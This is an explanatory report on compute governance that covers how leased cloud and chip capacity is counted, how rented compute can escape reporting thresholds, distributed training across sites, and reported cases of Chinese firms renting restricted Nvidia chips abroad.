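# Rented Compute in AI Governance: Cloud Leasing as a Gap, and How Leased Capacity Is Counted

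## What does compute-based governance measure, and what changes when compute is rented?

Compute is the processing capacity, or the amount of processing, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance aims to regulate AI by controlling or monitoring compute. Governments restrict who may buy advanced AI chips, ask developers to report large training runs, and attach safety duties to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations. The best-known example is US controls on chip sales to China. The European Union's AI Act also uses compute, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

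Each of these rules requires someone to count compute, which is easy when a developer buys chips, installs them in its own building and trains its own model on them. Some of the largest developers instead rent capacity from a cloud company or a chip-leasing firm, sometimes through a middleman, and the machines may be in a country where neither side has its headquarters. The party that supplies capacity for payment is the lessor, and the party that obtains the right to use it is the lessee, whatever the contract is called.

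### Why regulators count compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to AI models (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds it the easiest to govern. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by disconnecting it, whereas a published algorithm spreads easily. Chips can also be counted and their speeds measured. Only a few firms make them. When the paper was written, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips). One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

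Whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it. Sastry and colleagues note that a would-be user must either possess chips or, more commonly, rent the right to use them from a cloud provider. When compute is rented, the provider can cut off access, so a government that wants to use that power has to deal with the provider as well as the developer.

Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. A language model's error falls predictably as its training compute rises, which is why *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) considers compute a reasonable proxy for capability. Researchers disagree about how rough a guide it is. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three ways capability now arises after training: developers let a model reason for longer or sample many answers, embed it in software that gives it tools and memory, or compress it to run on small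 machines. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when answering. Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some other researchers defend thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some accept them only in combination with closer proxies.

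These objections weaken the case for rules about training more than they weaken the case for paying attention to chips in general. If part of a model's ability comes from the computation it performs while running (inference), the chips that run it matter too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore suggests a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. A lessee can use the same rented cluster for either training or inference.

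### What a rule can count

A regulator can measure how many chips a company possesses, how many are at one site, or how fast a cluster is (a group of machines linked closely enough to work on one task). These are stocks, and an inspector could in principle establish any of them in a day. The computation spent on one model is a flow that builds up over weeks or months, so a one-day inspection will not reveal it. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used both kinds of measure. It required firms to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, and developers to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

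The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number. Total FLOP measures the computation in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The two are easy to confuse in print. A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, each number has. Chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but with less precision.

Fleets mix several makes of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

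US export officials use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100, the 8-bit speed gives a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The 16-bit speed gives the same result, because the speed is halved (to about 989 trillion) and the bit length is doubled. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The US remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, has a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which the National Law Review converts to 758 H100s.

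All these figures describe what chips could do at their peak. To get from a stock of chips to a flow of computation takes two more quantities:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. A cluster of 1,000 H100s training in 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) performs 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training wholly in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double the number of operations, so a reported total means little without the number format.

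Using the 16-bit figures, a developer with roughly 3,250 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and one with about 13,000 would reach it in a little over three weeks. Hardly anyone would buy 13,000 chips for three weeks' work, but a lessee can rent them for that long and return them. An inspector who counts chips at the end of the year will then find a different tenant using them. Conversely, a customer with 758 H100s has enough to cross the American threshold but would need to run them continuously for more than a year to reach the European one.

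Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used. In the simplest version, the provider multiplies the peak speed of the rented machines by the hours of access and an assumed utilisation rate. Everything except the utilisation rate comes from data that providers already hold for billing. The result is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have split the capacity among several jobs.

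### Who controls the chips under each kind of contract

Rental arrangements leave the lessor with very different powers. In colocation, a building owner leases out space, power and cooling for servers that belong to someone else. A whole-cluster lease gives one lessee an entire installation, usually for years. Reserved cloud capacity consists of chips that a contract sets aside for one customer for a period, whether or not the customer uses them, while on-demand instances are machines that a provider bills by the hour or second. Both are forms of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers run their own software on a provider's raw computing capacity. A customer can also buy access to a finished model, without any control over the chips.

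| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who decides what runs | What the supplier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | The tenant, or a firm that leases chips to the tenant | The tenant; the building owner supplies power and cooling | The tenant | Power draw and little else |
| Whole-cluster lease | The lessor | The lessor or a contractor, sometimes the lessee | The lessee | Power and network traffic; more if the lessor also runs the management software |
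| Reserved cloud capacity | Usually the cloud provider | The cloud provider | The customer, for the term of the contract | Type of hardware, hours, power, traffic between machines, sometimes the load on each chip |
| On-demand instances | Usually the cloud provider | The cloud provider | The customer, for as long as it pays | The same, over shorter periods |
| Access to a finished model | The company that hosts the model, or its supplier | The host | The host; the customer only sends requests | The host can see the volume of requests |

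Cloud providers can observe more about their customers' computing than one might expect, but not the work itself. Heim and colleagues reviewed privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. All providers have billing data, such as the hardware configuration and hours of use, which customers can hardly falsify. They also record power consumption and traffic between machines for maintenance. By design, they normally cannot inspect code or training data. They can observe even less when they rent out "bare metal", machines on which the customer installs all the software, although they still control the network.

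Real contracts do not fit neatly into the table's rows. SpaceX trains its own Grok models but also supplies a rival developer, Anthropic, with capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, under what its prospectus calls "Cloud Services Agreements" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. This is in substance a whole-cluster arrangement, even if the contract uses another name.

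The terms also leave unclear how much compute a lessee "has". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists Anthropic's obligations to each supplier. Anthropic owes Broadcom about $161.2 billion in rent on five-year equipment leases that it can exit only on default. The SpaceX capacity could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Reserved capacity can therefore exceed metered use, which is the chip-hours the customer consumed, and a regulator has to choose which to count.

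It is even less clear how to count chips that run finished models for a cloud provider's customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. The developer may be unable to move those chips to research, but it has often earned money from them. Epoch AI uses each company's accounting to decide whether to count the chips as the developer's. It counts those serving Anthropic's models as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. It does not count those serving OpenAI's models as OpenAI's because, before 2026, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI thinks this choice changes its estimates by around 10 to 25%, which is acceptable in research but harder to accept when enforcing a legal limit.

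### The parties in a lease chain

A single rented cluster may involve a chip owner, a building owner, an operator who keeps the machines running, an intermediary who rents capacity and rents it out to others, and a lessee who runs a model. One company can fill several of these roles. In an ordinary cloud contract, the provider often owns the chips and the building and operates the machines.

Anthropic's recent deals split ownership and use of compute among several companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one buildout, which covers more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and five data centres from the cloud company Fluidstack. The chips and the buildings are financed separately. A special vehicle bought the chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that,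 according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Five other companies raised about $15.2 billion in loans to construct the buildings, and Google gives conditional support in case Fluidstack stops paying. The legal owner of the chips is thus a financing vehicle that will never train a model. Fluidstack is an intermediary between the building companies and Anthropic, and Google designed the chips, backs part of the rent and competes with Anthropic.

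Anthropic plans to lease more computing capacity through a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners supply the property and electricity and run the data centres day to day, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

### Owner, site and user in different countries

Rented compute can involve several governments, because the data centre, its operator and its users may be in different countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, the paper's proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because it relies on public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. Even so, a great deal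 of capacity is evidently located in one country and operated by a company from another. The host state can claim authority over what happens on its soil and the operator's home state over the company, and the users' country may also make a claim.

The user of rented chips can be in a different country from the chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that worked remotely on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. American officials who check where the chips went and Indonesian officials who count the chips on their territory will both find them in Indonesia, but neither check will show that the work comes from Shanghai. To learn that, someone has to ask who is using the chips and get a true answer from the data centre or its customer.

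A count of owners would also miss the leading American developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but the two companies owned very little of that hardware. The uncertainty is wide (the 90% interval for Anthropic runs from 0.84 to 1.72 million), but even the low end is far more than the company owned. The same count would overstate Google's use. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million. Google rented part of the rest to other firms, including Anthropic.

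## How can rented capacity go undeclared?

Rented capacity can be missing from a regulator's count even when everyone involved has obeyed the law. There may be no rule requiring anyone to declare it, or the rules may give the lessor and the lessee different duties, neither of which covers the capacity. Somebody may also be hiding it, and this is the only case in which better inspection helps. If the rules leave the capacity out, an inspector can have full access to a site and still find nothing that anyone should have reported.

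### Gaps in the rules, and concealment

For years, nobody had to declare Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. Six months before the remote-access rule, Tan described these rentals as perfectly legal, even when the data centre was in the United States. American law controlled the export of chips, and using a chip remotely from Shanghai does not move it across a border. Selling chips to a company operating in the United States was not an export either, even if the company had a foreign parent. Many of the rental contracts run for five to seven years.

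Other capacity goes undeclared because neither the owner nor the tenant has to report which tenant is using which chips. An owner may have to register a large cluster without naming the tenant. The tenant may have to report a large training run but not the chips, because it does not own them. A regulator with both filings cannot tell whether the model was trained on that cluster. If the owner and the tenant are in different countries, the filings may go to different governments.

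*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among cloud providers to avoid oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to the way money launderers split payments to stay under reporting limits. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. It could look like ordinary purchasing to an outsider, since Anthropic, for example, openly rents from Google, Amazon and SpaceX at the same time.

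### What each party's records leave out

When a developer rents from several providers, only the developer can add up its total compute. Each provider can estimate from its billing records what the customer computed there, but it does not know about the customer's other contracts. Suppose a developer rents 1,200 H100s from each of three providers and uses them all for one 90-day training run, in 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation. Each provider would calculate about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. An honest report from the developer would include the total. A government that relies on the providers' reports will miss the run unless someone combines them. Kryś and colleagues expect parallel structuring to be hard to detect as long as providers do not share information.

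An intermediary hides the user from the owner, whose records list the intermediary as the customer. The intermediary knows who rents from it, and the final lessee knows what it runs but perhaps not whose chips it is using. A contract with an affiliate has a similar effect without adding a link to the chain, because the provider's records list a subsidiary and include the ultimate parent only if the provider asked. Tan points out that anonymous shell companies can also obscure who owns a customer. Long chains can also cause overcounting. If the owner, the intermediary and the lessee all declare the same chips, a regulator who adds up the declarations will count them three times.

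Short leases are a problem of timing. A lease that lasts longer than the interval between two counts must be running on at least one count date, while a shorter one, such as a three-week rental, may appear only in the two parties' own invoices. How often a regulator needs to count therefore depends on how long training runs last. A very long run makes little economic sense, because a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses this formula for the longest sensible run:

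**T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending on development. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. With either figure, an annual count could miss a frontier run, while a quarterly count would catch any run that came close to the limit and stayed on the same cluster. Strict regulation would make runs easier to catch. Rahman estimates that if an international agreement slowed progress in chips and algorithms, the longest sensible run would grow to about two years.

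A lessee can also spread work over several sites that each fall below a reporting threshold, so no operator has to report its site. Only the lessee knows that the sites are being used for one model, and a rule about clusters might not require the lessee to report anything.

Finally, some computation goes uncounted because nobody regards it as part of the "training run". In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can run on other machines with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 nodes (separate machines or groups of machines) to write attempts. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet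 scale?* (2025), the machines that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so a count of the updating machines alone would have missed four-fifths of the total.

When a developer rents machines to generate a model's attempts at training tasks, the provider may be unable to tell this work from serving a chatbot's users. The developer knows how much compute the work used, but will include it in the declared total only if the definition of training requires it. Generating synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same difficulty, and the developer may have done it months earlier under a different lease.

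### Can developers train one model on distant clusters?

Applying a rule to each site separately matters more if separate sites can usefully work on one model. Training normally needs very fast links. In the usual method, data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, work on different text and average their corrections after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second.

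DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, has each group train alone for many steps and then send only the change in its weights. The method averages these changes across the groups and uses the result to update the shared model, from which the groups continue training. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups send 500 times less data, and quality drops slightly. Later versions also compress what they send.

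Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. A lessee with clusters at several providers would be doing distributed training, for which the evidence is strongest. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building but used more than 100,000 across several buildings for Llama 4. The links between buildings carry less data than those inside them and have up to four times the delay. Meta still kept its chips busy, mainly by sending corrections between buildings while the chips kept computing. It now wants to connect regions that may be more than 200 km apart, because no single location can supply enough power. In a test by NVIDIA, two data centres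 about 1,000 km apart, with about 3,000 GPUs in all, trained a 340-billion-parameter model at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

Google has shown that much slower links between sites can be enough for training, at least for small models. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing internet connections between data centres can provide. In the accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), models of up to 9 billion parameters did as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. Different groups of chips could be of different generations, and could join or leave during the run. This would help a lessee who can't get the same hardware everywhere or keep it until the end. The paper's results for more than a million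 chips come from simulations run on roughly a thousand real ones.

Decentralised runs over the ordinary internet are far smaller. The table gives their compute, estimated with the standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens (the word fragments in the training text).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
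| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Orion-100B (2026, stopped early) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model fully trained this way. It had about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). The newsletter judged that the result would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was old-fashioned by 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compare it with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on a conventional cluster with nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on several tests of common sense. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison is only a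 rough measure of how much the slow links hurt performance. Pluralis-8B used even weaker hardware. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained it in 40 days.

In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the experiment closest to using separately rented clusters. Macrocosmos obtained 48 older A100 GPUs from several providers, in five US data centres, and gave each GPU a slice of a 100-billion-parameter model. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-centre setup, and it spent a further 18% of its time on synchronisation. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money. The run is evidence that hardware from several providers can work together on one large model, but it hardly tests how good a finished model would be.

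Training becomes less efficient as the number of separate groups grows, because copies that train alone drift apart and their average is worse than any one group's progress would suggest. Epoch AI reports from earlier experiments that going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 groups implies that the same result would take six times the compute. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100-megabit connections would cost about three times as much as in one cluster. A developer with a few large rented clusters and good links between them should lose much less, although nobody seems to have published such a run at frontier scale.

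### Thresholds set per site

A regulator that sets a threshold per site has to define a site. Counting by building would already have split Meta's 100,000-GPU job into several smaller ones. Counting by campus would work better for Google's new Virgo network, which is meant to let a whole campus work as a single system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. But counting by campus would also fail once companies train across regions.

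Lowering the threshold has limited effect. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing limit on training compute using only sites too small for any registration scheme yet proposed, though the hardware to exceed the highest limit would cost billions of dollars. The simulation extrapolates its main efficiency estimates a long way, from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman considers the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman would track chips individually and add a limit on a cluster's total memory, since a cluster needs enough memory to hold the model. The US remote-access rule instead has a provision on "linked data centers".

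Thresholds on a model's total FLOP hold up better. The total does not depend on where the chips are, and an inefficient, scattered run needs more FLOP to reach the same quality, so it crosses the threshold sooner. But only the developer is sure to know the total. Limits on how many chips a country or company can obtain also remain effective because, as Kryś and colleagues stress, the new methods change where the computing takes place without reducing how much a developer needs.

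It is uncertain how quickly the problem will grow. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models, but their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that they will, because volunteer networks are unlikely to gather enough chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. Epoch AI's argument is convincing for volunteer networks, but a company with enough money can rent chips instead, and its obstacles are cost and the risk of being discovered.

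### Why a frontier run is hard to hide

Developers prefer large sites because chips in one place can exchange data quickly and one team can maintain them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first. SpaceX's Colossus 2, one of the largest systems, has about 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, whereas training Covenant-72B used about 160 B200s at a time.

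Frontier-scale data centres are conspicuous. In 2025 the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues compare to the consumption of 80,000 households. Rahman, who is pessimistic about small sites, accepts that nobody can hide a frontier-scale site from satellites and grid operators. Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

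Splitting a run into smaller pieces makes each site less visible, but the run becomes less efficient, so the developer needs more chips in total, and more people have to know about it. Using more sites shortens the run but adds places that someone might notice, while using fewer lengthens it and gives a whistleblower or an investigator more time. Rahman expects that some developers would still choose a long run.

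A lessee doesn't have to buy or house the chips, but its suppliers keep their own records. Each additional cluster adds a contract, a series of payments and a company whose engineers know how heavily the lessee uses the machines. Few companies can supply tens of thousands of closely linked chips, so a lessee that wants a frontier-scale cluster has to use a large supplier, which knows how much capacity it has sold. A lessee can avoid depending on one supplier by using many small ones, but each of them will have records of its business.

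These traces are better evidence of how much capacity exists than of who is using it. A satellite image of a data centre looks the same whether the owner or a tenant is training the model. Cloud providers could often find out more, but they generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, as Tan notes.

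## Which cases of renting restricted chips are documented?

The parties to these deals have rarely announced them. Most of what the public knows about Chinese companies renting restricted chips comes from newspapers that spoke to insiders or obtained documents. There are also a few official statements and some licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026. Many outlets may repeat details that only one newspaper has a source for.

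American rules did not generally stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely until 19 November 2026. The rentals in the table therefore appear to have been lawful when the parties agreed to them, as long as the chips had reached the data centre lawfully. That condition matters most for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China.

| Customer | Where the chips are | Chips | Reported value | Main evidence | Lawful at the time? |
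|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About $100 million | Newspaper investigation | Yes |
| Tencent | Near Osaka, Japan | About 15,000 B200s | About $1.2 billion | Newspaper report | Yes |
| ByteDance | Johor, Malaysia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Site data and a supplier's revenue | Yes, if ByteDance rented the chips |
| Moonshot | Thailand | Uncertain | Uncertain | A White House official's accusation | Remote use, yes; the official also alleged illegal purchases |
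| Tencent (cancelled) | Oracle sites in Southeast Asia | Up to 100,000, type unknown | About $7 billion | Unnamed insiders | Yes |
| Alibaba, from Megaspeed | Malaysia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Documents that Bloomberg reviewed | Renting, yes; moving chips to China without a licence, no |

### The first reports, INF Tech and Tencent in Japan

The United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, according to the US Department of Justice. Over the next two years, reporters found that Chinese companies could rent such chips from American firms instead. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, the use of Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. Many smaller cloud providers in the United States, Europe and Asia were also open to Chinese customers. These offers are good evidence that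 a market existed, but they don't show how much was rented. Tan also counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities that sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, though some of them may never have got it.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of about 2,300.

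Tan thinks the cluster was big enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. This is fair if "frontier" means the very largest models, but the cluster was not small by the standards of existing rules. The remote-access rule's threshold is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. INF Tech had about seven times that many. The same threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, so one newer chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, and INF Tech's cluster to about 5,300. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under two months.

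Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, made a far bigger deal the following month. It agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider about $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. By the same conversion, they equal about 34,000 H100s. The data centre is near Osaka, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

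### ByteDance in Johor

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Alibaba are the two largest customers of Southeast Asia's data centres, according to a Financial Times article by Massoudi, published in Spanish translation as *Oracle cancela acuerdo de US$ 7.000 millones con Tencent*. Much of the capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, calculates that three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the remaining capacity is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

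The link between these sites and ByteDance is partly an inference. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, and few other companies fit the description. The revenue figure is therefore good evidence that ByteDance occupies most of DayOne's space. It is weak evidence of who owns the chips there, because DayOne may only be providing colocation for chips that belong to somebody else, such as a cloud company that leases them to ByteDance.

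Oracle is a simpler case of a cloud supplier. Massoudi describes it as a major provider to ByteDance in Asia, with several data centres in Malaysia.

Tan concludes that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Senator Maria Cantwell cited similar reports in a 15 November 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. She complained that the Commerce Department had left the route open despite warnings.

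### The accusation against Moonshot

The case of Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, has been politically influential but is poorly documented. In 2026 the company released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of also accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

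These are separate accusations. Buying the hardware in breach of export controls would have been a crime, but using it remotely was legal. Bloomberg reported that the official made the accusations in a public post without coordinating with the Commerce Department. The post is a much weaker source than a contract or an indictment.

A few days later, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, began a review. It set out to list the countries where black markets move Nvidia chips into China and, separately, the countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for enforcement officers because remote use was still legal.

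ChinaTalk reports that an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of the use of Blackwell chips. Even if the analysis is right, it would not show whether the developers rented the chips or smuggled them.

### Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent

At the end of September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had signed its largest overseas lease. Oracle would give it access to up to 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centres for five years. The contract was worth about $7 billion, of which Tencent was to pay around 30%, or $2.1 billion, in advance.

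Infobae reports that Tom's Hardware calculated Tencent's price at about $1.60 per chip per hour. That is about a third less than the $2.35 an hour that the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated for an H100 on a one-year contract. Some discount is normal for a customer that commits for five years and pays so much upfront. Neither company disclosed the type of chip, so it is unclear how good a bargain this was. The type also affects any count of compute, since 100,000 Blackwell chips would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

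Oracle cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns about it, the Financial Times reported on 4 November. Massoudi adds that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, but the newspaper attributes the cancellation to Washington. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) notes that the agency could not immediately verify the report, and that Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to questions. Bloomberg's *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* also relies on the Financial Times, so the many articles about the deal rest on one newspaper's sources, two of whom described the American intervention.

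Tencent has since come close to acknowledging the general practice. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that, after the remote-access rule appeared, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies would all have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". Lau did not refer to any particular lease.

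The contract was still lawful when the officials persuaded Oracle to cancel it, because BIS did not announce the remote-access rule until 16 November. Infobae reports that ByteDance and Alibaba still had large leases with American providers when Oracle cancelled this one.

### Owning chips through a subsidiary

ByteDance and Alibaba have also tried to obtain their own chips outside China. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential licensing data from the Commerce Department. According to ChinaTalk, the data include applications for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for the two companies' own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, meaning it neither approved nor refused them.

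An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same rated speed, so the companies wanted more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was using roughly that much capacity at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about that much in total.

The same release indicates how much demand licensing left unmet. Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Some of the chips it did not get may be among the 1.12 million for Southeast Asia.

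A Chinese company may need a licence to put its own chips in Malaysia but can rent identical ones there without one, because export controls on physical goods depend on who receives them. If ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary takes delivery of a chip, a Chinese group has acquired it, and the US Commerce Department can require a licence even though the chip never enters China. If a Malaysian or American cloud company takes delivery, the recipient is not Chinese, even if ByteDance then uses the chip full-time. In May 2026 the department issued guidance that limited supplies of advanced chips to Chinese companies' Asian subsidiaries. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of its Asian buyers by July. Leases such as Tencent's with Oracle were still legal.

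Owning chips also gives a company more control than renting them. A lessor can cancel a lease, as Oracle did, but an owner can use the chips for as long as they work, sell them, or ship them elsewhere. Chinese-owned chips abroad are therefore a greater smuggling risk than chips that an American cloud company owns and operates, even if the same engineers in China use both.

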